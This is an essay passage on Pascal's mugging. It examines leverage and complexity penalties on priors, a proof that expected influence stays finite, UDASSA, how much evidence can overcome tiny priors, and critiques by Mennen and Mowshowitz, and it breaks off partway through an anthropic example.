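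A better remedy is to apply the penalty to the agent's whole position. If the mugger will keep either all 2,000 promises or none, the person facing him controls 2 million lives however the mugger divides the payments, so every penny offer should get the probability assigned to controlling 2 million lives. The difference then disappears under both the 1/N and 1/N² priors, so the divided offer is no reason to prefer one rate to the other. The better reason for stopping at 1/N is that counting deciders justifies a penalty of that size and no larger.

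*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also claims, correctly, that an agent with the proportional prior can lose only a finite amount over time. If an offer is worth c to the agent and each broken promise halves c, the agent can lose at most c + c/2 + c/4 + ... = 2c over successive muggings. An agent whose probability shrinks too slowly has no such limit on its losses, because the mugger can follow each broken promise with a bigger one.

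The notes also try to derive the rate from complexity, though only as an intuition. The number 3^^^^3 is short in our notation but might be extremely long in another language, and Gwern suggests that averaging over all languages would make a number's complexity equal to its size. It is unclear how to average over infinitely many languages. Even if someone could, a complexity of N bits gives a prior of 2^-N, not 1/N. For N = 1,000, that is about 10^-301 instead of one in a thousand.

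Under a penalty of 1/N, ordinary long shots can still be worth taking. The chance that a single vote changes the result of an election with N voters is very roughly 1/N, and the result affects about N people, so the two factors cancel and the expected benefit of voting can be worth the trip to the polls. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends priors that work against vast payoffs, partly on the grounds that they leave this case for voting intact.

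### Why 1/N is not enough by itself

*Pascal's Muggle* illustrates one weakness of the bare penalty with a dialogue. A mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars, and the agent gives this a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. The mugger points out that the expected result is one life saved for five dollars. The agent thinks it can do better by giving to charities that reduce the risk of human extinction, but it also likes to do good on a smaller scale, so it asks whether he would save 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny. The mugger agrees. The probability is now 500/3↑↑↑3, so the expected number of lives saved is still one, and the agent pays the penny.

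A smaller constant would avoid this problem. If the agent gives a promise to save N lives a probability of one in a billion divided by N, every offer is worth a billionth of a life, and paying a penny for it amounts to paying $10 million per life. A leverage penalty alone, with a small enough constant, is therefore a good defence against a single mugger.

But no constant makes the sum over all possible promises finite. Besides its chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people, the agent has a 1/(3↑↑↑3 + 1) chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 + 1 people, and so on through all the larger numbers. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, or a billionth of a life with the smaller constant, and there are infinitely many of them.

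The weights also cannot be probabilities, because their total is too large. Deciding the fate of exactly N people rules out deciding the fate of exactly N + 1, so the probabilities for all values of N can total at most 1. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, because the third and fourth terms together exceed 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. Even if every term is multiplied by a billionth, the total passes 1 when N reaches about 10 to the power of 434 million, which is far less than a googolplex.

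An agent whose probabilities add up to 1 can still have an infinite expectation, because a finite expectation also requires the sum of N × P(N) to be finite. Suppose the agent considers only promises of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on lives, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, but each promise adds one life to the expectation, just as each prize in the St Petersburg gamble adds the same amount. Even a penalty of 1/N² is not enough when the agent considers every whole number. The weights then have a finite total, but multiplying each by N gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit.

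A penalty of 1/N³ would make the sum finite, but it would triple the number of bits of evidence the agent needs to believe a true promise. Yudkowsky's combination also makes the sum finite and requires much less extra evidence, at least for numbers with short descriptions.

### The finite sum

Let K(N) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints N, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The combined penalty gives a weight of 2^-K(N)/N to the hypothesis that the agent's choice decides the fate of exactly N beings. *Pascal's Muggle* says only that with both penalties the whole thing "should converge", but the proof is short:

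1. The hypothesis contributes N × 2^-K(N)/N to the expected number of beings affected. The two Ns cancel and leave 2^-K(N).
2. The expected number is therefore the sum of 2^-K(N) over all N.
3. Now toss a fair coin repeatedly and read the results as the bits of a program. The chance that the tosses spell out the shortest program for a particular N is 2^-K(N).
4. No program is the beginning of another, so one series of tosses cannot spell out two of them. The chances therefore exclude one another and add up to at most 1.
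5. The expected number of beings affected is at most 1.

The weights also total at most 1, because each is at most 2^-K(N). The agent can give whatever is left over to the hypothesis that it has no special leverage. With the looser factor of 100/X from Hanson's count, the bound becomes 100 instead of 1. The proof also works for complete descriptions of worlds, with the length of the whole description in place of K(N). As long as the value at stake in each being is bounded, every choice has a finite expected utility. The good and bad outcomes each have a finite total, so the order in which the agent adds them does not matter.

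This penalty is steeper for some numbers than for others. A googolplex takes so few bits to describe that its weight is only modestly below one in a googolplex. A patternless number of a hundred digits has no description much shorter than the digits themselves, which take about 332 bits, so its weight is around 10^-200 instead of 10^-100. A mugger might seem to gain by naming only round numbers.

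Penalizing the number's complexity makes very little difference to the mugger's offer, because a liar is about as likely as an honest magician to name a particular patternless number. The number's complexity therefore roughly cancels when the agent compares the two, leaving the factor of 1/N and the complexity of the story about magic. If the story takes 1,000 bits, the offer is worth about 10^-301 of a life whatever number the mugger names, which is too little to justify paying even a penny. The number's complexity does matter for all the promises that nobody has made, which were the source of the infinite sum.

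### After the evidence comes in

With the combined penalty, an agent's expectations stay finite whatever it observes. A prior with finite expectations would be of limited use if the first surprising observation made them infinite. De Blanc showed that if an agent has unbounded utility and an ordinary complexity prior, no observations can make its expectations finite.

Let E be anything the agent observes, and let P(E) be the nonzero probability it gave to E beforehand. When E occurs, Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of each hypothesis h by P(E given h)/P(E). Since P(E given h) is at most 1, no weight can grow by more than a factor of 1/P(E). The expected number of beings affected was at most 1 before the observation, so afterwards it is at most 1/P(E). For example, an event that the agent thought had a one in a billion chance can raise the expected number to at most a billion.

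This bound is finite but can be very large. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of about 10^-301, so after the agent watches one, the bound ensures only that its expected influence is at most 10^301 lives. In practice the tosses barely change the agent's expected influence, because they are as probable under the mugger's story as under the alternatives. An observation raises it only if that observation is more probable when the stakes are high, and how the agent responds to such evidence is a separate problem.

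### What the combined prior could describe

Complexity and leverage are largely unrelated, and Yudkowsky wondered whether penalizing both might be inconsistent. Probabilities are supposed to reflect what the world is like, so he looked for a possible reality in which the combined penalty would give the true frequencies.

His candidate in *Pascal's Muggle* is a version of the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV" multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists. Each world gets an amount of reality equal to 2^-K, where K is the length of its program, and its parts share that amount equally. If a world has 3↑↑↑3 parts, each receives 1/(3↑↑↑3) of the world's total. Yudkowsky calls this reality "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name meant to stop him from mistaking his confusion for a theory.

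Suppose that one world takes 10 bits to describe and has a million parts, while another takes 20 bits and has a single part. The first world has a weight of about one in a thousand, so each of its parts has about one in a billion. The second world has a weight of about one in a million, all of which goes to its only part. An agent is therefore about a thousand times more likely to be somewhere in the large world than in the small one, but about a thousand times less likely to be any given part of the large world than to be the only part of the small one. The large world's size lowers the probability of occupying a particular position in it, not the probability of the world itself. If one position controls all the others, its weight of 2^-10 divided by a million is the combined penalty.

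This shows that the two penalties are consistent, since a model satisfies both, but it is much weaker evidence that they are true. Yudkowsky finds some encouragement in quantum mechanics, where the probabilities of different outcomes behave a little like a fixed quantity that flows between configurations and divides among them. He also allows that the agent's beliefs may need this structure even if reality does not have it.

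Dividing a world's weight among moments also penalizes the promise of a very long life, which a count of people would miss. Bostrom's mugger makes this kind of promise, offering Pascal a longer life rather than the chance to save a crowd. If Pascal is going to live a googolplex days, hardly any of them come before his decision, so a random day of his life is very unlikely to fall that early. This argument treats Pascal's present day as a random draw from his own life, which is harder to accept than treating him as a random draw from a population. People remember only the days they have already lived, so they are rarely in doubt about which day they are living through.

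The same numbers can also measure how much the agent cares about each being, rather than how real that being is. With this second meaning, the agent has a fixed amount of concern to spread over everyone who might exist, and a mugger cannot increase the total by adding people. Yudkowsky does not take this view, and an agent that did would have replaced its unbounded utility with a bounded one.

### Paying for a location

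Equal shares are possible only in a world with finitely many parts. The measure that Wei Dai defended in 2007, which Yudkowsky challenged with the arrow in orbit, divides the weight unequally, so it can also handle infinite worlds. It is usually called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". According to *UDASSA*, a page of wiki notes on the theory, Dai first proposed it on a mailing list called everything-list, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. By then Dai had given it up for updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates decisions without first working out how likely it is to be any particular observer.

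UDASSA applies the complexity penalty directly to experiences. A complete scan of someone's brain at one moment can be written as a string of bits, and the weight of that moment is the probability that a randomly chosen program prints the string. A program that listed the bits would be very long. Supporters of the theory expect the shortest program to have two stages, first simulating a world from its laws and initial conditions, then finding the observer in it and copying out the relevant bits. If the first stage takes K bits and the second takes L, the moment has a weight of about 2^-(K + L). Nobody has proved that the shortest programs divide into these stages, but most reasoning about UDASSA assumes that they do.

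The second stage takes about log₂ N bits for a typical observer among N (33 bits for one of 8 billion people), because there are not enough shorter codes for all of them. This gives the leverage penalty of 1/N without a separate argument about deciders.

In an infinite world, observers who are harder to find get smaller weights, and the total stays finite for the same reason as in the convergence proof. This gives each moment the kind of definite share Yudkowsky needed. The notes on UDASSA acknowledge that the shares are strange. Someone whose location takes 10 bits fewer to describe than a neighbour's has about a thousand times the neighbour's weight, though neither feels more real than the other. A person's weight should even rise and fall during a walk in the park, as they get closer to or further from landmarks that make their position easy to specify.

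### When the pivotal position is easy to find

Singling out one of N observers takes log₂ N bits when nothing distinguishes them, but the person who holds the switch is easy to describe. A program might find this person by searching for the decision on which all the other lives depend, and such a program need not get longer as the population grows.

Suppose the mugger's world takes 1,000 bits to describe and finding the person in the alley takes another 500. That person has a weight of 2^-1500, or about 10^-452. If a googolplex lives depend on the choice, the expected number of lives is 10^-452 times a googolplex, which is still practically a googolplex. Finding a typical member of that population would take about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, so the pivotal person avoids almost the whole penalty. The mugger can therefore win again by naming a larger number, and the sum is infinite again.

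The search program would probably need far more than 500 bits, because it would have to recognise a decision inside a simulated world and work out what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. But even a million bits would reduce the weight only to about 10^-301,030. That would defeat a mugger who promised a googol lives but would make no difference to one who promised a googolplex. The limit on how many positions can have short descriptions doesn't help either, because the mugger needs only one such position.

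Having power over everyone else makes an observer stand out and therefore easier to locate, so the discount tends to go to the positions that the penalty is meant to make improbable. This makes the problem more serious than it would be if high leverage and an easy location went together only by accident. Nobody knows how large the discount is, since the shortest program for finding a given observer is uncomputable in general and depends on the choice of programming language. The agent would still think that the mugger was almost certainly lying, but the probability it gave to his telling the truth would have stopped falling as his promises grew. That leaves the agent in the same position as Pascal after he had named one probability for every offer.

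UDASSA can still work if the agent also uses these weights to measure value, which also solved the case of the infinite line of people with switches. Then, as long as no single moment can be worth more than some fixed amount, an easily found decider causes no problem, because the googolplex other people together can have no more than the fixed weight of their world. But this is again the agent with a fixed amount of concern, whose utility is bounded. It also no longer counts lives equally, since one person who is easy to find may matter more than many who are not.

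An agent that wants to keep counting lives equally has to use Yudkowsky's equal shares, which apply the full factor of 1/N to the decider however easy the decider is to describe. This works in finite worlds, and the proof that the sum is finite holds, but the penalty is then an extra rule rather than a consequence of preferring simple descriptions. In infinite worlds, no equal shares add up to 1, so any division must favour some positions over others, and the agent needs a further reason to think that the pivotal positions are not among those favoured. *Pascal's Muggle* does not give one. Yudkowsky described the proposal there as his best current idea and as weak even by his own standards, and he later changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

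## What the penalty does when the evidence is strong

An agent with the combined penalty gives nothing to a stranger who offers only words. The case is harder when he also has evidence, because a prior low enough to make him harmless may also be too low for any evidence to overcome. *Pascal's Muggle* takes its title from this danger. In the Harry Potter novels, Muggles are non-magical people who don't notice magic even when it happens in front of them.

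### The torn sky and the dark-energy equations

In the post's opening scene, the agent gives the stranger's offer about one chance in a googolplex of being genuine and refuses to pay. The man's clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies inside them, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, showing him at a keyboard. People in a nearby street scream, so they can evidently see it too. The agent still declines. The man suggests rearranging the planets and waiting for the observatories to confirm it, or letting the agent experiment with the program that runs the googolplex people. The agent replies that no evidence could ever be enough, and the man vanishes.

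The agent does take the evidence in the sky into account. It can believe that the man is a Matrix Lord, because the penalty applies only to the agent's own influence over others. But it cannot believe that its five dollars will save a googolplex lives, so each new miracle makes it more confident that the man is very powerful and is lying about the lives.

A few days later, the same agent is working at a physics institute when a colleague shows it some simple equations that explain dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The equations exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. The agent calculates that if they are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. Humanity could destroy itself first, so everyone alive today would have some influence over whether those people ever exist, and the agent concludes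 from this that the equations must be wrong.

The colleague looks for a loophole and suggests that the equations might be true, but that everything she does happens to raise and lower the chance of that future by exactly equal amounts. The agent answers that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so her share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion subtracts 13 from an exponent of 10^100, which makes no practical difference.

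This is more worrying than an agent that mistrusts the wizard in the alley, because this agent rejects a well-confirmed theory over what somebody might do with it in the distant future. It has also drawn the wrong conclusion from the penalty. Hanson's count is evidence against the combined claim that the equations are true, humanity survives to exploit them and the agent is one of the few people who came first, but not against the equations by themselves. An agent that followed the count would reject whichever of these claims had the weakest support. It would accept the equations and become certain that humanity will die out, or that some obstacle will prevent anyone from using them on that scale. This is the Doomsday Argument again, at odds of about a googolplex to one. The agent could watch a small computer run on dark energy and remain sure that nobody would ever build enough of them.

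### How much a lifetime of observation can show

The agent in the alley defends its refusal by comparing amounts of information. The eyes send the brain about a hundred megabits a second, which early processing reduces to about one megabit. That is more than enough to learn the result of 100 coin tosses, but not to provide the 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence needed to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex.

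Later in *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky estimates the strongest evidence that anyone could ever receive. He assumes a megabit of sensory data a second for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. The ceiling follows in three steps:

1. A century lasts about 3.16 × 10^9 seconds, so the brain receives about 3.16 × 10^15 bits of data.
2. At best, the mugger's story predicts each of these bits with certainty. Any rival story gives the same bit a probability of at least one in a trillion, because an error could have produced it. Each bit of data can therefore multiply the odds by at most 10^12, which amounts to about 40 bits of evidence.
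3. If the errors are independent, the whole century multiplies the odds by at most 10^12 raised to the power of 3.16 × 10^15, which is about 10^(3.8 × 10^16).

Yudkowsky gives the ceiling as 10^(10^26). The exponent is more than two billion times larger than his assumptions support, but he meant the figure as an absurdly generous limit, and correcting it strengthens his conclusion. The agent would have to observe perfect evidence for about 2.6 × 10^83 centuries to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex.

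Real evidence is far weaker than this, because errors are not independent. A dream, a stroke or a skilful hoax can corrupt millions of bits at once. If the agent assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to a hallucination that looks just like the real thing, seeing the torn sky can multiply the odds by at most about a billion. A longer and more coherent display would make hallucination less likely, but by far less than a factor of a trillion per bit.

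Counting observers gives the agent some reason to stay unconvinced. If the mugger is telling the truth, at least a googolplex people exist. Even if each has only one chance in 10^(3.8 × 10^16) of hallucinating the scene in the alley, the number who do is 10 to the power of (10^100 − 3.8 × 10^16), which is still practically a googolplex, while only one person really sees it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about 3↑↑↑3 lives, where he expects even Boltzmann brains, minds formed by chance arrangements of particles, to outnumber the people who truly hold such power. In a world that large, anyone who sees the sky open should suspect a hallucination. But the same reasoning would justify dismissing any other evidence a human being could receive, so it explains why the agent can't learn but doesn't solve the problem.

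### Stakes as large as the reachable universe

The penalty is much less severe for the largest stakes that ordinary physics suggests. *Pascal's Muggle* assumes that the galaxies humanity could reach contain about 10^80 atoms, and very loosely equates these with 10^80 centuries of life. The hundred billion humans who have lived so far account for at most 10^11 of those centuries. If they decide what happens to everyone else, the prior probability of being one of them is about 10^11/10^80 = 10^-69. Yudkowsky allows up to ten such decisions to settle anyone's fate, which raises the prior to about 10^-68. Since 2^226 is about 10^68, an agent needs 226 bits of evidence to reach even odds that it is one of these early humans.

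Yudkowsky thinks that looking around a room provides many times the evidence needed to overcome the penalty. The eyes deliver a megabit a second, and hardly any of the 10^80 centuries will include the experience of living on Earth in a biological body.

The megabit argument is weak because most data, like a run of coin tosses, are not evidence of which planet the agent is on. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often early humans have such experiences than everyone else does. For even odds, at most about 10^11 of the other life-centuries, or about one in 10^69, can look from the inside just like a life on early Earth.

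Random hallucination does not threaten this condition. If every second of all 10^80 centuries brought a burst of random noise, there would be about 3 × 10^89 bursts. The chance that one burst matches even 10,000 chosen bits of what the agent sees is 2^-10,000, or about 10^-3,010, so the expected number of matches is practically zero. But dreams, games and historical reconstructions are not random, since people make them out of memories and records of real lives. If such reconstructions took up only one life-century in 10^60, there would be 10^20 of them, or a billion for every real one. The agent would then have about one chance in a billion of being an early human, and it could not find out by looking around the room, because the reconstructed rooms would look the same.

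The 226 bits are therefore available only if the future contains almost no convincing copies of the past. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he says that he is taking the world at face value, and he treats simulated observers as a separate question. He also argues that an agent that accepts a prior of 10^-68 at face value should not then dismiss every likelihood ratio on the grounds that people are often overconfident, or it will never be able to believe that it lives on Earth. His general rule is that an agent's picture of the world must make its experiences at least as rare as its leverage is large. Under this rule, an agent can believe it has extraordinary influence as long as hardly anyone without that influence would see what it sees.

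By this measure, being an unusually influential human adds little to the improbability of being an early human at all. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that is one of 10^4 people who contribute substantially to a project that saves the galaxies. Being one of 10^4 people instead of one of 10^11 lowers the prior by a further factor of 10^7, which takes another 23 bits of evidence to overcome. Those 23 bits may be harder to get than the first 226, because a room on Earth looks much the same whether or not the project will succeed.

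### Paying without believing

Strong evidence can lead an agent to pay the mugger even if it still doesn't believe him. In another dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars, the agent refuses, and the sky opens. The agent still thinks the probability that he is honest is "so tiny that God couldn't find it with an electron microscope", but it hands over the money. It would earlier have given the display less than one chance in a billion, so it raises the probability of his story from 1/3↑↑↑3 to at least 10^9/3↑↑↑3. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, it therefore expects to save at least a billion people by paying.

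If the agent gives a promise to save N lives a prior of c/N, and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of L, its new probability is about L × c/N, as long as this is still far below 1. The expected number of lives saved is then about L × c, because N cancels out. The agent's response is therefore proportional to the likelihood ratio, and would be the same for an offer of 3↑↑↑4 lives backed by equally strong evidence.

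Whether the agent should pay the mugger depends on what else $5 can do. If a charity saves one life per $5,000, then $5 saves 0.001 lives on average, and the agent should pay the mugger only if L × c is greater than 0.001. With the leverage penalty alone, c is about 1. If the Matrix Lords story also has 100 bits of complexity, c is 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31.

| Likelihood ratio in the mugger's favour | Expected lives saved, leverage penalty alone | Expected lives saved, with 100 bits of complexity added |
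|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 (evidence against him) | 0.0001: refuse | 8 × 10^-35: refuse |
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 1: pay | 8 × 10^-31: refuse |
| 10^9 | 10^9: pay | 8 × 10^-22: refuse |
| 10^27 | 10^27: pay | 0.0008: refuse |
| 10^28 | 10^28: pay | 0.008: pay |

With the leverage penalty alone, the agent should pay before the sky opens, and should refuse only if the evidence against the mugger is stronger than a thousand to one. The agent's first refusal in the dialogue therefore requires a smaller constant than the dialogue's arithmetic uses. With the complexity penalty added, the agent refuses at first, as it should, but it still refuses after a display that favors the mugger's claim by a billion to one. It starts paying at a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 × 10^27, or 90 bits.

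How strongly an improbable event supports a hypothesis depends on how likely the event would be if the hypothesis were true. A one-in-a-billion display in the sky multiplies the odds by a billion only if an honest Matrix Lord would be practically certain to produce it. If only one honest Matrix Lord in a thousand would do so, the likelihood ratio falls to about a million.

A lying Matrix Lord could also tear open the sky. Since no lives depend on his promise, the hypothesis that the mugger is lying has the same 100 bits of complexity but no leverage penalty. Suppose that, before the leverage penalty, honest and lying Matrix Lords are equally probable, and that either would certainly produce the display. Let p be the probability of seeing it in a world without Matrix Lords. The expected number of lives saved is then 2^-100/(p + 2^-100). If p is 2^-90, this is about 0.001, the break-even point.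 As p gets smaller, the expected number rises towards 1 but can't exceed it. Once the agent is sure that it is dealing with a Matrix Lord, further miracles have no effect, and it will never pay the mugger more than about $5,000.

Only evidence that distinguishes honest Matrix Lords from liars can raise the expected number of lives above 1. If the mugger kept 20 small promises, each of which a liar would have had an even chance of breaking, that number would rise by a factor of 2^20, to about a million. The telescope data in the physicist's story are more like the miracles than the kept promises, because they support the equations equally well whether or not humanity survives to use them.

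Acting in proportion to the evidence is much better than ignoring the sky, but Yudkowsky calls the reasoning "a bit suspicious". He is uneasy about an agent that hands over its money while claiming a probability on the order of 10^9/3↑↑↑3 that this will do any good. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* acknowledges that a prior against large effects does not eliminate recklessness, because the prior may still favour some long shots and evidence can shift it.

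In 2017 Alex Mennen, a critic of the leverage penalty on the forum LessWrong, proposed a test that shows what is odd about this state of mind. Suppose that after a convincing display the mugger adds that, if he has been telling the truth about the lives, some surprising claim X is also true. The agent can later bet on X with somebody else for ordinary sums. Most people would treat the mugger's remark as some evidence for X and might take the bet at good enough odds. The penalised agent gives the remark no weight, because its only reason to believe X is a story to which it assigns practically zero probability. It will still pay the mugger, because multiplying by the N lives at stake makes up for the tiny probability, but in every decision where those lives are not at stake it acts as if the story were false.

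Mennen also tries to explain Yudkowsky's unease. If value really rises in proportion to the number of lives saved, a 10^9/3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people is well worth five dollars, and there is no reason for unease. Mennen argues that someone who thinks no prize could justify paying for so small a chance has a bounded utility function, whether or not they admit it. This is persuasive about settled preferences, but someone who briefly doubts a strange calculation may just as easily be doubting the probability.

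### Revising the prior itself

Yudkowsky thinks that if he saw the sky tear open, he would question his prior of 1/3↑↑↑3. In his preferred version of the dialogue, he stares upwards, admits that he has a lot to rethink and hands over the five dollars. He will listen carefully if the mugger wants to explain why that prior was wrong.

The argument in *Pascal's Muggle* rests on calibration. Evidence that favours a false hypothesis by 10^10 to 1 should turn up at most about once in 10^10 trials, so a well-calibrated agent that faced one such trial a day would wait about ten billion days for it. Suppose an agent gives some fact a prior of 10^-100 and then meets evidence this strong in its favour. Bayes' theorem would raise the probability to 10^-90. *Pascal's Muggle* argues that the agent should instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks, and whether it was justified in assigning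 a prior of 10^-100.

The mugger then closes the sky and points out that they were only imagining it. He argues that if the agent would take him seriously after such a display, and no display can have a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26), then his story must already have a probability of at least about 10^-(10^26). Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that probability is more than enough to justify paying the five dollars.

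Mennen makes the same argument with more modest numbers. Suppose the agent gives the sky one chance in 10^12 of opening and, if it did open, would give the mugger one chance in a thousand of being honest. The probability of both is 10^-15, so the prior probability that the mugger is honest must be at least that high, however many lives he promises. To keep a prior of 1/N, a coherent agent would have to put the chance of ever seeing such persuasive evidence at no more than 1,000/N.

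Yudkowsky accepts that his position is incoherent and attributes this to limited computing power. Someone who has not found a proof of a theorem might reasonably give it a probability of 50 percent. After seeing a lemma that makes the proof obvious, they might give the lemma and the theorem together a probability of 90 percent. This would be impossible for an agent that had already worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. The person has learned something about their own axioms that they had missed. He thinks he could similarly discover a mistake in his prior by seeing the sky, but the mugger has to show it to him and not just ask him to imagine it.

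Mennen replies that Yudkowsky's comparison with a mathematician counts against Yudkowsky's own view. The mathematician only has to think of the lemma, not observe anything new. Likewise, someone who has imagined the open sky and worked out what they would believe has already done the thinking that their limited computing power had prevented. Yudkowsky also argues that an agent must assign tiny probabilities to most hypotheses to keep the total at 1. But ordinary complexity priors keep the total at 1 without a special penalty for large promises, and nobody could consider anything like 10^(10^26) separate hypotheses. Mennen suggests giving no hypothesis about the world a probability below roughly 10^-(10^26). This floor would be disastrous for anyone whose utility grows without limit with the number of lives, but this does not trouble Mennen because he thinks utility should be bounded.

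The most natural way to make the revision precise is to have the agent doubt its own prior from the start. Suppose it gives million to one odds that the combined penalty is correct and gives the remaining millionth to a plain complexity prior. If the story about an honest Matrix Lord takes 100 bits, a display that rules out ordinary explanations leaves the agent with roughly one chance in a million that the promise is genuine. This agent is coherent and open to persuasion, but even before the display it gives the promise a probability of about 10^-6 × 2^-100, or 8 × 10^-37, which does not depend on N. A googolplex multiplied by 8 × 10^-37 is still practically a googolplex, so the agent pays even without the display. De Blanc's infinite sums also return, because even a very small share of the plain complexity prior produces them.

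In a second method, the agent keeps the combined penalty until it observes something to which it gave less than one chance in a billion, then switches to the plain complexity prior. The possible switch doesn't affect its earlier choices, because the agent deliberately leaves it out of its calculations until then. But any particular sequence of 30 fair coin tosses has a probability below one in a billion, so the agent needs a way to tell which surprises count. Yudkowsky requires the fact to be "distinguished enough to be written down in advance", which suggests that it should have a short description but sets no threshold.

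The bigger problem with the trigger is that, after the switch, the agent has unbounded utility and a plain complexity prior, so its expected utilities diverge and it has no basis for any choice, including whether to pay the mugger. It would need a new prior that let it believe this mugger without making it vulnerable to all the others. Yudkowsky does not provide one, and he calls this part of his proposal "formally a tad underspecified". A person may be able to live with that, because people rarely have an explicit prior to abandon. But Yudkowsky was looking for a prior to write into an AI, and its designers would have to specify what replaces it.

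### Refusing to reward cheap claims

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in 2017 that one should refuse the mugger before the sky opens and pay afterwards, but he thought the agent's policy explained this and its prior needed no leverage penalty. He already gave the mugger a much better chance than five in a googolplex of being a Matrix Lord before the sky opened, and afterwards he would still think he was probably dreaming, hypnotised or out of his mind.

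The display changes the incentives. If people pay muggers for stories alone, anyone who can tell a story can profit, and the more people pay, the more muggers there will be. Mowshowitz compares this with robbery. Robbers carry guns because people hand over their money to someone with a gun, and if people also handed it over to someone with a banana, robbers would carry bananas. Paying after a mugger tears open the sky doesn't encourage cheats, because anyone capable of that could get five dollars more easily in other ways.

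This advice is sound when the stakes are moderate. Suppose a letter asks for $5 and, taken by itself, has an expected benefit of $50. If answering it would bring 20 fraudulent letters that the recipient would answer the same way, the policy would lose $100 to fraud, so it is better to throw the letter away. Mowshowitz would apply the rule only to numbers that somebody has made up. When people can check the figures, he thinks they should care much more about saving 20,000 birds than 2,000.

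One commenter doubted that the danger was real, because hardly anyone impersonates Matrix Lords. Someone worried about attracting impersonators could pay until they became too frequent or asked for too much.

Yudkowsky raised a more serious objection in the same comments. The harms Mowshowitz lists all occur in the ordinary world, and without a leverage penalty, even a tiny probability of saving a googolplex lives vastly outweighs them. Suppose a policy of paying attracted ten million cheats, who took $5 each. At $5,000 a life, that $50 million could have saved 10,000 people. If the mugger's story has a probability of 10^-301, the expected benefit of paying is still practically a googolplex lives. An agent that counts lives without limit would accept the cheats, and far worse, for that chance. The incentives can determine whether the agent should pay only if something has already prevented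 the googolplex from dominating the calculation.

Mowshowitz answered that his decision also affects people outside the ordinary world. He argued that agents who reason as he does also live in the other simulated worlds, and perhaps among the ancestors of the Matrix Lords, who might never have built the Matrix if they had spent all their time cheating one another with such stories. He added that these agents cannot all get to save an enormous number of people, and that on average they can perhaps expect to save no more than about one life each. This limit is Hanson's count in a different form. He also conceded that, before he met the mugger, his probability of meeting a genuine one with no evidence might be low enough for him to ignore the possibility.

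The policy reply does not help the physicist, because she has no cheats to discourage. Nobody is trying to get money out of her by making the equations fit. Without a leverage penalty, an agent would have to treat even a tiny chance of a googolplex descendants as more important than everything else it cares about.

Mowshowitz's answer calls for comparing whole policies. Suppose there are N copies of the agent, which all choose alike. In one possible world, an honest Matrix Lord approaches a single copy and will kill the others if it refuses to pay. In another, there are no Matrix Lords, but a fraction f of the copies meet an impostor and lose $5 each if their policy is to pay. If the first world is r times as probable as the second, and a life is again worth $5,000, paying is the better policy when r × N × 5,000 is greater than f × N × 5. N cancels here as well, so the condition is that f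 is less than 1,000 × r. With r at 2^-100, the copies should pay only if fewer than about one in 10^27 of them meets an impostor. Impostors who only tell stories are much more common than that, but impostors who can tear open the sky might not be. The threshold is the same 90 bits as before, although this time the agent has not penalised any belief about its own influence.

Mennen had used the world with the honest Matrix Lord to argue for paying, until readers pointed out the matching world of impostors. In a sequel, *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, he accepts their correction but denies that it settles the question. The linear utility hypothesis holds that each additional life is worth the same however many others there are. On that view, the agent must also consider a world with N² copies, in which honest Matrix Lords approach N of them and each controls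 the fate of N others. This world is large enough to outweigh both earlier ones, and it favours paying. An equally large world with only impostors then favours refusing, a world with N³ copies favours paying again, and so on. Mennen compares this to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which never settles on 0 or 1.

The combined penalty guarantees a finite total, but this does not prevent the problem, because the total covers only what one agent can expect to affect from its own position. An agent that chooses a policy for all its copies also has to add up the copies, and Hanson's argument does not guarantee that their expected number is finite. Mennen illustrates the difference with a world that has an even chance of containing one person or two. If everyone there bets on which it is and every win counts equally, a win in the two-person world counts twice, so they should bet on that world at odds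 of up to 2 to 1. These are also the odds given by the self-indication assumption, which cancels the leverage penalty. If an agent values lives in this way and chooses for all its copies, whether it should pay the mugger depends on which possible world it considers last.

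## Counting the people who wrongly believe they can help billions

Hanson's count shows that few people can decide the fate of many. Whether an agent should therefore doubt that it is one of those few depends on how it should reason about which of the world's inhabitants it is. Philosophers call such beliefs self-locating, and the two best-known rules for them give different answers about the mugger. The answers are closer once the agent also counts the people who hear the same offer from a liar.

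### One offer under two rules

The self-sampling assumption (SSA), which yields Hanson's penalty, requires the agent to treat itself as a random draw from a group of observers called the reference class. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) states this formally as a rule that if a fraction k of the class has some property, the agent's probability of having it is also k. The rival self-indication assumption (SIA) first multiplies the odds of one world against another by m/n, where m and n are their respective numbers of observers in the class, and then makes the same draw.

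Suppose an agent starts out thinking two possible worlds are equally likely. World A has 10 people, and a mugger deceives one of them with a false offer. World B has a million people, and one of them receives an honest offer and decides whether the others live. The agent has just heard an offer.

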